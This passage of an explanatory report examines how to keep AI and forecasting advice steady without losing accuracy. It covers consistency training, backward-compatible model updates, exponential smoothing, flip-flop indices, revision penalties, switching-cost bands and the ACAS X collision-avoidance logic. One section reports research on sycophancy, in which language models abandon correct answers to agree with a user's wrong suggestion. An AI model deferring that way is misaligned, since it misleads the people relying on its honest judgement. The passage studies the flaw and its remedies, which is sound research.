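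Two methods gave perfect consistency, but one of them lost accuracy. The trained model was the most accurate, and most of its advantage came from the reasoning. Without it, the improvement in the Brier score fell to 2.7%. The reasoning probably helped because the forecaster had found useful evidence under one wording and missed it under another. Simply forcing the two answers to match would have lost the chance to find out which was better informed.

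Wording can also change a model's prediction more than the probabilities it gives. Schröder and colleagues asked models for the most likely score of a match and the probability of each result, varying which came first. The order made no detectable difference to the Brier score. But when the probabilities came first, the models predicted a drawn score four percentage points more often, even though they gave draws a slightly lower probability on average.

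### When the user disagrees

Models also tend to defer to the person asking, which is usually called sycophancy. In an early test, the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, a simulated user challenged a model's first answer and gave the model a chance to revise it.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried to train models at Google DeepMind not to change their answers to suit the user. They took ordinary multiple-choice questions and added a remark in which the user favoured a wrong answer, along the lines of "I like answer A". They recorded each model's response to the plain question, then trained it to give the same response when the remark was added, so nobody had to write the training answers by hand.

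They tested the results on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion and how often it answered plain questions correctly, before and after training.

| Model | Avoided the wrong suggestion | Correct on plain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
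| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

The four Gemma models became steadier without losing accuracy. Gemini, the strongest model, had the least room to improve and may have lost about a point on plain questions. A second method trained the model so that its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the question, matched those for the plain version. This worked about as well on most models, but on Gemini it raised resistance by less than a point and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

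Making a model consistent by training it to agree with an older one can reduce its accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of its own fresh answers, its accuracy on plain questions dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it gave in to the user more often than before.

Consistency training shares a weakness with averaging. It assumes that the answer to the plain question is good, and if that answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat it under pressure. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much.

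This second risk matters for advice because disagreement often comes with information. The system should probably not change its answer if the official only says "I doubt it will snow", but it should if the official adds that the road crew has just measured four degrees. Every suggestion in these tests was wrong, so the tests don't measure how often a trained model would also resist a user who was right. The user's opinion also came with the question rather than after a first answer, so the figures are weaker evidence of how a model copes with an argument over several turns.

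### When a better model makes the team worse

A new model can hurt the people who use it even if it is more accurate on average. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

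To test the idea, the researchers paid people to play a game in which they decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no net gain. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a rule that players could learn, such as failing on every blue square.

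Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update removed mistakes without adding any, so Marvin now failed only on small blue squares. These teams did better than teams with no update. For other players, the update introduced mistakes on objects Marvin used to get right. These teams did worse than teams that kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because the players had to lose money to learn the new rule for when Marvin failed.

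This result depended a lot on the payoffs. A player who knows exactly when to trust Marvin earns an average of 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. The better model is worth at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, while a single unexpected mistake costs 16. Bansal and colleagues chose a heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions. Where a mistake costs about as much as a correct answer earns, an incompatible update would do much less damage. The players also had no knowledge of their own to check Marvin's advice against, unlike a doctor or a school official.

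The researchers measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the snow vendor tests two models on 100 past Fridays. The old model makes the right recommendation on 80 of them and the new one on 85, but both are right on only 70. The compatibility is 70/80, or 0.875, and the new model, though more accurate overall, is wrong on ten Fridays that the old one got right.

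Ordinary training takes no account of whether a new model keeps the old one's correct answers. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, then trained their replacements on 5,000. The replacements were more accurate every time, but they got between 24% and 60% of the old models' correct answers wrong.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

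new loss = L + λ × D,

where L is the usual penalty for the new model's errors. D equals L on examples that the old model got right and zero on the others. With λ = 1, a mistake counts double if the old model would have avoided it. With λ = 0, the formula is ordinary training.

Raising λ increased compatibility and reduced accuracy in all three tasks. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, but the last gains reduced it much more. No single rate describes this trade-off, so a developer has to plot the curve for each system and choose a point on it.

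Bansal and colleagues also tried penalties that pulled the new model's probabilities towards the old model's, but these did worse than penalising new errors. One version made the new model copy the old model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Even the version limited to correct answers made it copy the old model's poorly calibrated confidence. Smoothing in general loses less accuracy when it preserves what the old model got right than when it preserves all its outputs.

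Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, pointed out that a new mistake matters only to people who meet that kind of case. A dermatologist who mostly sees moles on faces loses out if an update makes the AI less accurate on faces, however much it improves elsewhere. Their method gives extra weight to the cases in one user's history. They reported that it increased the area under the curve of accuracy against compatibility by about 20% on average, compared with the general method.

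Individual results differ widely from the average. In a test with ten students on a tutoring system, one student's curve improved by more than 300%, while five gained less than 8% or did slightly worse. The method depends on a user's future cases resembling past ones, and the researchers shuffled each user's records so that they would. A user whose work changes over time may gain less. With personal versions, two officials could also get different advice about the same storm.

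These ideas are harder to apply to an adviser that gives probabilities. The vendor can count new mistakes only in recommendations, such as whether to close the school on Friday, because a 40% chance of snow doesn't turn out right or wrong. Only someone who can retrain the model can use the penalty. A school district that buys access to a language model can compare the old and new versions on past cases, but it has to accept the new version as it is or look for another supplier.

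### Which changes cost accuracy to remove

Changes caused by random word choice and rounding errors are the clearest cases that a vendor can remove without losing accuracy. These changes have nothing to do with the weather, so averaging answers cancels them and improves the figure. Reproducible software also prevents them but requires more computing. Accuracy suffers only if the vendor tries to save money on that computing by retraining the model to be more decisive.

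Vendors can reduce sensitivity to wording without losing accuracy if they use the differences between answers to find a better one. Simply forcing the answers to agree may lose accuracy. It is less clear whether a model can be made to give way less to users' opinions without such a loss. Training removed some of this tendency with little or no loss of accuracy on plain questions, but the effect has not been measured in cases where the user has information the model lacks.

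A new model can be made somewhat more compatible with the old one with little loss of accuracy, but removing more of the changes it brings makes the advice less accurate. Keeping the old model would avoid all of the changes but give up the whole improvement. That can still be the better choice for a while if users have learned where the old model fails and an unexpected error would do serious harm.

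## Smoothing stated confidence and what it costs in accuracy

Averaging ten runs from the same morning reduces noise while still using the latest evidence, but the vendor has to pay for ten runs every morning. Reusing figures from earlier mornings is cheaper and also steadies the stated confidence, but those figures lack the latest evidence, so the confidence is slower to change when it should.

### How exponential smoothing works

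A standard way to reuse old figures is exponential smoothing, which mixes the model's latest estimate with the last figure shown:

s(t) = a·p(t) + (1 − a)·s(t − 1).

Here p(t) is the model's estimate at update t, s(t) is the stated confidence, and a is a number from 0 to 1 that the vendor chooses. With a = 1 there is no smoothing, and with a = 0 the stated confidence never changes from its first value. For values in between, each estimate's weight shrinks by the same proportion at every update but never reaches zero. With a = 0.3, the newest estimate has a weight of 30%, the one before it 21%, and the newest five together 83%.

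This setting turns the official's daily figures for the week from 30%, 40%, 30%, 45%, 25% and 40% into 30%, 33%, 32%, 36%, 33% and 35%. The daily changes add up to 13 percentage points instead of 70. If the original figures moved only because of noise, the official has lost nothing.

Now suppose that the estimate has been 20% for some time when a storm changes course. The estimate jumps to 80% and stays there, but the stated confidence takes much longer to arrive. To see what the delay costs, suppose the true probability is p and the system states s. The expected Brier score is

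p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

The first term on the right is the expected score for stating p itself, and the second is the cost of stating something else.

| Update after the jump | Model's estimate | Stated confidence | Added to the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 38% | 0.176 |
| 2 | 80% | 51% | 0.086 |
| 3 | 80% | 59% | 0.042 |
| 4 | 80% | 66% | 0.021 |
| 5 | 80% | 70% | 0.010 |
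| 6 | 80% | 73% | 0.005 |

The fifth figure is really 69.9%, so an official who acts when confidence passes 70% has to wait for the sixth update. That takes a morning if updates are hourly, but the official's whole week if they are daily. During the wait, nobody overseeing the display can see how far the estimate has already moved.

If an AI believes an event is 80% likely and says so, its expected Brier score is 0.16, where lower is better. If smoothing makes it say 38% instead, the expected score rises to 0.336, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. By the second update, the smoothed forecast scores about the same as always saying 50%. Over all the updates, smoothing adds a total of 0.346 to the expected scores, about half of it at the first update.

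These losses in accuracy assume that the model was right to jump to 80%. If the evidence justified only 50%, the first smoothed figure of 38% is much closer to the right value than the model's 80%. Smoothing can therefore reduce the error at first for the models that Akke and colleagues found to overreact to new results. But by the sixth update the smoothed figure is 73% and still rising, so smoothing only delays the overreaction if the model doesn't correct it.

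### When the reduction in noise is worth the delay

When the true probability stays constant and each estimate has independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the smoothed figure settles at

a²σ² × [1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)⁴ + …] = σ² × a/(2 − a).

With a = 0.3, this is about 18% of the original variance. Averaging six runs on the same morning would remove slightly more noise, with no delay.

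The figure looks even steadier than this suggests, because the average squared change from one update to the next falls to a²/(2 − a) of its original size, or about 5%. Anyone who judged the improvement by how steady the figure looks would therefore overrate it.

If the noise has a standard deviation of five percentage points, it adds 0.0025 to the average Brier score, and smoothing with a = 0.3 removes about 0.0021 of that at each update. It would take 168 quiet updates to make up for the error that smoothing adds after the single jump from 20% to 80%. The added error grows with the square of the jump, so it is much smaller for small changes. A ten-point change adds less than 0.01 in total, which five quiet updates make up for.

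The best value of a therefore depends on how large the noise is compared with the real changes. Suppose the probability that the evidence supports changes at each update by an unpredictable amount with variance q, and the noise has variance r. The average addition to the Brier score is

[(1 − a)²q + a²r] / [a(2 − a)].

The q term is the error caused by the delay, and the r term is the noise that remains. Their total is lowest when a²/(1 − a) = q/r. The table shows the result for noise of five points. Without smoothing, the added error would be 25 ten-thousandths in every row.

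| Typical real change per update | Best a | Added to the Brier score at the best a (ten-thousandths) | Added at a = 0.3 (ten-thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.18 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 2 points | 0.33 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 points | 0.62 | 15.5 | 28.4 |
| 10 points | 0.83 | 20.7 | 100.5 |

If real changes are about two points, a = 0.3 is almost ideal and removes two-thirds of the error caused by noise, but if they are about ten points, the same setting makes the advice four times worse than not smoothing it. A vendor who chose the value of a in a month of small changes could easily have the wrong one for a month of large changes.

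The formula uses only the average squared change, so it gives the same value of a whether the probability drifts by two points at every update or stays still for 99 updates and jumps by 20 points on the hundredth. A fixed a works poorly in the second case. The best setting, 0.33, is too high for the first 99 updates, when all change is noise, and far too low for the hundredth, when the display moves only seven of the 20 points.

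Van Belle and colleagues measured how much accuracy real forecasts lose when they are smoothed. They used about 48,000 monthly series, many of them economic, from the M4 forecasting competition, and daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products from its successor, M5. Their forecasts gave a range of possible values rather than one probability, so they measured error with the continuous ranked probability score. For each possible value, this score takes the squared error in the forecast probability that the outcome will fall below it, then adds up these errors. They measured instability as the average distance between successive forecasts for the same period.

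| Weight on the newest forecast (a) | M4: rise in error | M4: fall in instability | M5: rise in error | M5: fall in instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8% | 22% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 43% | 0.6% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 11.5% | 67% | 1.5% | 72% |
| 0 (keep the first forecast) | 29.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 100% |

In the last row, ignoring all new data raised the error by 29% on M4 but by only 4% on M5, where the latest sales evidently did little to help predict the next fortnight. This explains the other rows, since smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly when new data add little. Even the lightest smoothing made these forecasts slightly less accurate, though Van Belle and colleagues cite earlier work in which light smoothing improved both accuracy and stability.

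Old forecasts can also be useful in ways that exponential smoothing misses. Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025), in *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?*, studied a year of rain forecasts from Météo-France, the French weather service. The service runs a set of 17 simulations four times a day and takes the share that produce heavy rain as the probability. The latest run tended to overestimate a risk that none of the previous three runs had shown, and to underestimate one that all three had shown.

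Marchal and colleagues fitted a simple statistical correction based on how many earlier runs had shown the risk. For rain above 30 millimetres, it raised a forecast of 20% to about 30% if the risk had persisted, and cut it almost to zero if the risk was new. Most new risks were small, so the correction for large new ones rests on few cases. Still, the correction improved calibration, whereas simply pooling the four runs barely did. Exponential smoothing would have left a persistent 20% at 20%, while the correction raised it above what any of the runs had shown.

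### Measuring instability

A vendor who wants to trade accuracy for stability needs a measure of stability. Adding up the daily changes is crude, because a steady climb from 20% to 80% scores the same as a zigzag whose moves total 60 points but that ends where it began. Meteorologists have devised several indices that distinguish the two, though each misses different cases.

In *Forecast Inconsistencies*, Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson measure jumpiness with an index, which is the average difference between two successive forecasts over an area, divided by how much the forecast values vary across that area. They count a change as a jump if the index is more than half its usual size, and two jumps in a row in opposite directions as a "flip-flop".

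They applied it to two and a half years of European forecasts from ECMWF and the UK Met Office. Jumpy forecasts were only slightly less accurate than steady ones, so jumpiness was a poor predictor of error. The spread among simulations within one run predicted error well. The two centres' forecasts also jumped together much less often than two forecasts from the same centre did. New evidence about the weather should have moved both centres' forecasts together more often, so many of the jumps probably came from the forecasting systems themselves.

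The jumpiness index reduces each forecast to a single value at every point on the map, so it is zero if the average forecast stays the same while the uncertainty around it doubles. Averaging over an area can also hide changes, since a rise in one corner may cancel a fall in another.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology uses a flip-flop index, which measures reversals and ignores trends. As Griffiths, Foley and colleagues define it in *Flip-Flop Index* (2018), the index for n successive forecasts is

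(sum of the sizes of all changes − difference between highest and lowest forecast) / (n − 2).

The official's six figures span 20 points and the changes between them total 70, so the index is (70 − 20)/4 = 12.5 points. Smoothing with a = 0.3 reduces it to below 2. *Circular Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues, 2021) explains that the index counts how often the forecasts cross a user's threshold for acting after the first crossing, adds this up over all possible thresholds, and adjusts for the number of forecasts.

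The index can differ between equally accurate forecasts. *Flip-Flop Index*, a documentation page for the forecast-checking program `scores`, gives an example with two sets of 10,000 simulated temperature sequences that have identical squared errors. The index exceeds one degree in 19% of the first set and 85% of the second, where the errors tend to alternate.

The index doesn't use the outcome, however, so a steady approach to the truth scores the same as a steady drift away from it. It also doesn't measure delay. The model's jump from 20% to 80% and the slow climb on the smoothed display both score zero because neither reverses.

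A vendor should not aim for an index of zero either. In the two-coin example, heads followed by tails moves the probability from 25% to 50% to 0%. Both changes are correct, but they give a flip-flop index of 25 points.

Sometimes the steadier system is also the more accurate one. Griffiths and colleagues compared official Australian wind forecasts, which meteorologists prepare by hand, with an automated blend of several weather models. Over the last three days before the event, the circular version of the index, designed for wind directions, exceeded 30 degrees in 2.5% of the official sequences and 0.5% of the automated ones. The automated forecasts were also slightly more accurate over those days, and their stability came from combining models rather than from withholding new information.

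*Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) describes Uwe Ehret's 2010 convergence index, which counts how often successive forecasts move away from the eventual outcome or swing from one side of it to the other. The index gives more weight to late errors, excludes small wobbles, and ranges from zero (perfect convergence) to one. It does not measure how large the errors are, so Ehret recommends using it alongside a measure of accuracy.

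Ehret designed the index for amounts of rain, and it would suit a single probability badly. The outcome would always be 0% or 100%, so if a forecaster lowered the chance of snow from 30% to 20% for good reasons and it snowed anyway, the change would count as an error. Scores would reflect luck as well as judgement unless the vendor averaged them over many cases.

A forecast of how many inches will fall can also widen or narrow while its centre stays the same. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measures this by tracking chosen quantiles, the values that the outcome has a given chance of staying below. The method works with almost any forecasting system but misses changes between the chosen quantiles. None of Zanotti's fourteen quantiles is between 25% and 75%, so they could miss a shift in the middle of the forecast.

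### Training a model to revise less

Instead of smoothing finished forecasts, developers can train the model to change its forecasts less. They add a penalty for revisions to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = error + λ × size of revisions.

A larger λ gives stability more weight. Ma and colleagues use a version of this called the accuracy and coherence score. Both parts compare whole ranges of possible values, so the score still penalises a forecast that keeps the same centre but switches between narrow and wide ranges.

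One study fitted a standard statistical model to each of 414 hourly series from the M4 competition in two ways. The conventional fit was optimised to predict the next hour. The new one minimised the error over the next 24 hours plus a measure of forecast revisions, given half weight (λ = 0.5). The study compared the two fits on the last 40% of each series.

In the typical series, the new fit reduced the variance among forecasts of the same moment by 15.8%. Its squared error one hour ahead was 3.9% higher, and in a quarter of the series it was at least 9% higher. The new fit was more accurate from three hours ahead onwards, by about 6% at nine to twelve hours.

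The new fit differed from the old one in two ways, since it was trained to forecast 24 hours ahead and also penalised revisions. The first change alone could explain the longer-range gains, and perhaps some of the stability, so the results don't establish that steadiness improved the longer-range forecasts. Longer-range accuracy improved further when Ma and colleagues gave distant hours more weight in training, which supports this explanation. To isolate the effect of the penalty, they would have to compare their fit with one trained for the same 24 hours with λ = 0.

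Van Belle and colleagues made that cleaner comparison, using a neural network that predicts the whole range of possible values. During training, the network forecasts the same period from two successive starting points and receives a penalty that grows with the distance between the two forecasts. The comparison version is identical except that it has no penalty.

Small penalties reduced instability by 30% on M4 and 65% on M5 when the developers accepted a 1% rise in error. Exponential smoothing reduced it by 23% and 60% for the same rise in error. The network probably did better because it can learn which inputs tend to cause useless revisions and respond to them less, whereas smoothing damps every revision by the same proportion.

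Large penalties reduced accuracy too much to be worthwhile. On M4, a penalty heavy enough to remove 95.5% of the instability raised the error by 47%, while never updating the first forecast removed all the instability and raised the error by 29%. The heavy penalty flattened the forecasts themselves, whereas the frozen forecasts were the best available when they were made.

The method can also target instability in chosen parts of the range. At the same 1% rise in overall error on M4, a penalty aimed at the extremes reduced instability by 51% there and 20% in the centre, compared with 40% and 24% for a uniform penalty. A penalty aimed at the centre worked less well, reducing instability by about 28% in both parts.

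When the developers applied the penalty to the extremes to steady them, error rose by 3.9% there but did not rise in the centre. A shop that orders stock based on a high estimate of demand might accept this loss of accuracy, since changing orders costs money, as the ordering simulation in the same study showed. A school official worried about heavy snow has more to lose, because heavy snow is an extreme and a new warning of it is the most useful thing the system can provide.

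Developers can also get steadier forecasts by retraining models less often. Zanotti tested ten machine-learning models, each trained on thousands of series at once, on three large collections of mostly sales data. Retraining ranged from weekly to none for a year. With less retraining, single-figure forecasts generally stayed as stable or became steadier, and their error rose by less than 5% even with no retraining. Probabilistic forecasts gained less. On daily data, their stability hardly changed, and their accuracy gradually declined for several models.

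Two older methods, which fit a separate model to each series, became steadier and less accurate the longer they went without retraining. So the larger models' small loss of accuracy may depend on what they learn from thousands of similar series. It probably also depends on conditions staying much the same, since a model could be stable only because it missed a change in its market or climate.

### Why revision penalties punish justified changes

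Penalties of this kind depend on how far a forecast moves and not on why. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ma and colleagues give the example of a sudden cold spell that raises demand for winter clothes. A forecaster would be right to raise the estimate, but the paper's score penalises the change as heavily as an equally large one made for no reason.

The effect is easy to calculate for a single probability. Suppose a system last stated s₀, now has a calibrated estimate of p, and chooses the figure s that minimises the expected Brier score plus λ(s − s₀)². The best choice is

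s = (p + λs₀) / (1 + λ).

This is exponential smoothing with a = 1/(1 + λ), so penalizing squared revisions one update at a time causes the same delay. A λ of 7/3 gives a = 0.3.

In the earlier example of a jump from 20% to 80%, a system that states 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, but the penalty adds 0.84, for a total of 1.00. If it states 38%, its expected score is 0.336 and the penalty adds 0.076, for a total of 0.41. Training on this loss would reward the system for stating 38% when it has good evidence for 80%.

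Augenblick and Rabin's result about movement implies that a rational adviser's stated confidence can move less on average only if the adviser knows more at the start or less at the end. An adviser with noisy estimates can also reduce movement by removing the noise. In Van Belle and colleagues' tests, the first gains in stability reduced accuracy only a little, and later ones reduced it much more. This may be because a small penalty can remove mostly noise, but a large one has to remove information as well.

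Ma and colleagues suggest calculating the smallest revision that would have achieved the same accuracy and penalising only the revision beyond that. They have not yet built this, and it would be difficult for one-off events. If the chance of snow rises from 20% to 80% and no snow falls, the rise may still have been justified, so a developer would need many similar cases to tell justified revisions from unnecessary ones.

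A simpler alternative for a language model is to run it several times on the same evidence and penalise differences between its answers, since those differences can't reflect new information. The model could still move from 20% to 80% when the storm changes course. However, the penalty would not prevent an overreaction that occurs in every run.

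## Steadying the recommendation while leaving the confidence alone

Parents rearrange their work when the school announces a closure, not when the estimate on the official's screen moves from 40% to 30%. A vendor can therefore make the recommendation harder to change and still show the model's latest estimate beside it. The estimate loses no accuracy, and the official can see every change in it.

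### From one threshold to two

Suppose that closing the school costs 2, in any units the official likes, and being caught open in heavy snow costs 6. If the probability of heavy snow is p, staying open has an expected cost of 6p, so closing is cheaper when 6p is more than 2. In general, it pays to act when

p > C / L,

where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss from failing to act. Here the threshold is 2/6, or about 33%.

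This rule ignores the cost of changing plans. Suppose each change costs 0.6, because the school has to contact parents and rebook buses. If the current plan is to open, closing now costs 2.6 in total, so the official should switch only when 6p is more than 2.6, which means a probability above 43%. If the current plan is to close, going back to opening costs 6p + 0.6. That is less than 2 only when the probability is below 23%. With k as the switching cost, the two thresholds are:

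- close when p > (C + k) / L
- reopen when p < (C − k) / L

In the band between them, the official should keep the current plan, whatever it is. The table applies both rules to the official's week, starting from a plan to open.

| Day | Stated confidence | One threshold (33%) | Two thresholds (23% and 43%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 30% | Open | Open |
| Sunday | 40% | Close | Open |
| Monday | 30% | Open | Open |
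| Tuesday | 45% | Close | Close |
| Wednesday | 25% | Open | Close |
| Thursday | 40% | Close | Close |

The single threshold changes the advice five times and the band changes it once. An official who followed every recommendation would incur losses of 5 × 0.6 + 2 = 5 with the single threshold and 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 with the band.

The band also blocks most changes that come from noise. Suppose the evidence supports 35% all week, but the figure varies with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of five percentage points. With one threshold, the recommendation changes on nearly half of all days. With two, a recommendation of "open" has about a 5% chance of changing to "close" on any day, and "close" has about a 1% chance of changing back.

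The recommendation still responds immediately to large changes in the estimate. If the estimate jumps from 20% to 80%, the recommendation changes that morning, whereas exponential smoothing would have shown the official only 38%. Inside the band, the current plan's expected cost is never more than 0.6 above the other plan's, because a larger gap would justify the cost of switching.

Oddly, two officials with the same costs and forecast can get different advice. On Thursday, when the forecast is 40%, the system advises an official who has already announced a closure to stay closed, and one who has announced nothing to stay open. Both recommendations are right if changing plans really costs 0.6.

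The rule is also short-sighted because it treats each day's decision as the last. If the official had ignored the system until Thursday, the advice would have been to stay open, with an expected loss of 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, slightly less than from following the band all week. But this example ignores the value of early notice, and parents who hear about a closure on Thursday night may not find anyone to look after their children.

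### Ordering early or waiting

In the ordering simulation by Van Belle and colleagues, waiting does cost money. The seller orders three periods ahead and can adjust the order twice. Extra units cost 20% to 30% more at the first adjustment and 40% to 60% more at the second. Cancelling a unit costs 30% to 50% of its original price at the first adjustment and twice that at the second.

These costs give the seller two thresholds as well. Take a product that costs 1.50 and sells for 10, with a surcharge of 25% and a cancellation fee of 40% at the first adjustment. The seller should order more only if the current order is below the 81st percentile of the new forecast, the level that demand has an 81% chance of staying under, and should cancel units only if the order is above the 91st percentile. At the second adjustment, the surcharge and fee double, and the thresholds move apart to about the 78th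 and 97th percentiles.

Under the two-threshold rule, using the steadier of the two equally accurate forecasters raised profit by 0.8% when the product sold for 10 and by 2.1% when it sold for 5. The gains were 1.2% and 3.5% for a seller who began more cautiously by ordering the median forecast. So a band does not remove the whole cost of volatile forecasts, presumably because their largest swings still cross it.

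A seller who waited until the last moment to order earned the same with either forecaster, because their final forecasts were equally good. But even with the jumpy forecaster, ordering early and adjusting under the two-threshold rule earned 8% more than waiting did at the higher selling price and 22% more at the lower one.

The simulation holds accuracy equal, so it shows that steadiness has value but not that it is worth giving up accuracy for. Van Belle and colleagues cite more direct evidence from inventory experiments by Pritularga and Kourentzes, in which steady methods with acceptable accuracy often led to better decisions than methods chosen for accuracy alone.

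### A cost on reversing instructions to pilots

Aircraft designers have penalized changes of advice in a system where a late change can kill people. Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system, traditionally TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. If the other aircraft then moves unexpectedly, the system may have to reverse its instruction. TCAS follows a large set of hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses the instruction with the lowest expected penalty, and a reversal adds to that penalty.

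*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version. The penalty is 1 for a near-collision and 0.01 each for a first alert and a reversal. Leaving other penalties aside, a reversal is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point.

To find the best instruction, a computer starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For each combination of positions, speeds and current instruction, it calculates the expected cost of every option and stores the results in a table, which the aircraft consults once a second. The current instruction has the same role as the school's current plan. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review partly written by developers of ACAS X, lists it among the few facts on which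 the choice depends. The reversal cost affects only the choice of instruction, so the estimates of where the aircraft are can change freely.

Working backwards also lets the system account for what may happen later, which the simple band does not. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, it may be unclear which will end up higher. ACAS X sometimes waits briefly before issuing an instruction, which helps it avoid having to reverse one later. TCAS has no such delay, according to Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

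In a million simulated head-on encounters, the 2011 version reversed its instructions 9,569 times and had 3 near-collisions, while TCAS reversed its instructions 197,315 times and had 169 near-collisions. The simulation used perfect sensors and the same simple model that the designers had used to optimise the system. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos present it as a stress test, not an estimate of performance in real airspace.

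Results were worse in more realistic tests. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded near busy US airports. The first version they tuned reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft.

The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal. After nine versions and fifteen months of adjustments, ACAS X reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS. It was also safer in simulations, where it cut the risk of a near-collision to 1.5% of what it would be with no system, compared with 3.6% for TCAS.

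These results show that a system can reverse less often than its predecessor and be safer, but they don't show that penalising reversals made it safer. The team also changed several other penalties, and all nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, including the one that reversed so often. The team penalised reversals because they surprise pilots, who may hesitate to follow them. The simulations used a standard model of how pilots respond, so they could not measure the benefit of surprising pilots less often.

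Holland and colleagues considered a reversal justified only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first instruction and created a new danger. Otherwise, the system's first instruction should have been better. A snow vendor could likewise review its own reversals by checking whether new observations arrived between the two recommendations.

*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021), a master's thesis from outside the design team, supports the safety result. In its simulations, the airliner version of ACAS X generally had a lower chance of near-collision than TCAS, but it was more sensitive to slow or missing responses from pilots and to errors in measured altitude. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists both among the collision avoidance systems mandated for operations in Europe.

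### When a reversal is necessary

Making reversals too hard can be fatal. In 2002 two airliners approached each other over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that one crew was not complying and telling the other to climb. Its rules did not allow that reversal. Engineers later changed them, and *TCAS II version 7.1*, a guide to the update, describes the new reversal logic as a significant safety improvement.

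The earliest research version of ACAS X could not change an instruction. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos added reversals in 2011 because they considered them critical to reducing the risk of collision. The later ban on second reversals brings back some of that risk, since the other aircraft might make two unexpected moves, but the designers judged that a string of contradictory instructions was worse.

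Überlingen also shows why a system needs a record of what people have done with its advice. On Tuesday the snow system recommends closing, but the official may decide to wait. If on Thursday the system treats the closure as announced, it will apply the 23% threshold and repeat "close" at 40%. If the official has announced nothing, the threshold is 43% and the right advice is "open". The vendor should therefore base the band on the official's actual plan, which someone has to enter into the system.

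### When the switching cost is wrong

A band works well only if the switching cost behind it is right, and that cost is often hard to know. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose their first set of costs "somewhat arbitrarily", and later designers adjusted them until the system's behaviour was acceptable. Katz and colleagues recommend methods for inferring how regulators, manufacturers and pilots want to balance safety against smooth operation. A snow vendor could set the two thresholds more simply, by asking the official how likely heavy snow would have to be before they announced a closure and how unlikely before they withdrew one.

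The two thresholds may not be equally far from 33%. If parents have already paid for childcare, withdrawing a closure could cost 1.2, while announcing one costs only 0.6. The lower threshold would then fall from 23% to 13%, and the upper one would stay at 43%. Costs can also rise during the week, as they did for the seller, so a band that is wide enough on Sunday may be too narrow by Thursday.

Switching costs also differ between users. A small school that can reach every parent with one message might have a switching cost of 0.1, which puts its thresholds at 32% and 35%. On the same six forecasts, its recommendation should change five times. A large district with hundreds of buses might have a switching cost of 1.5 and thresholds of 8% and 58%, so its recommendation should stay "open" throughout. If the vendor gives both the official's band, the small school's advice will change too slowly,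 and the district will be advised to close when it should stay open.

A vendor may also set the band wide for its own convenience, since customers are more likely to complain about a reversal than about advice that stayed the same for too long. Suppose it recommends closing only above 70%. At 65%, it still advises the official to stay open, which has an expected cost of 3.9, while closing would cost 2.6 including the switch.

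If the vendor publishes its threshold, the official can work out the switching cost. A threshold of 70% implies a switching cost of 6 × 0.7 − 2 = 2.2, which is more than the cost of closing the school. This puts the lower threshold below zero, so the system would never withdraw a closure, even if the chance of snow fell to zero. If the vendor keeps its thresholds secret, the official's best clue to them is a figure of 65% next to the word "open", and smoothing the confidence as well could remove that clue.

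## Whether people trust an adviser less when its advice changes

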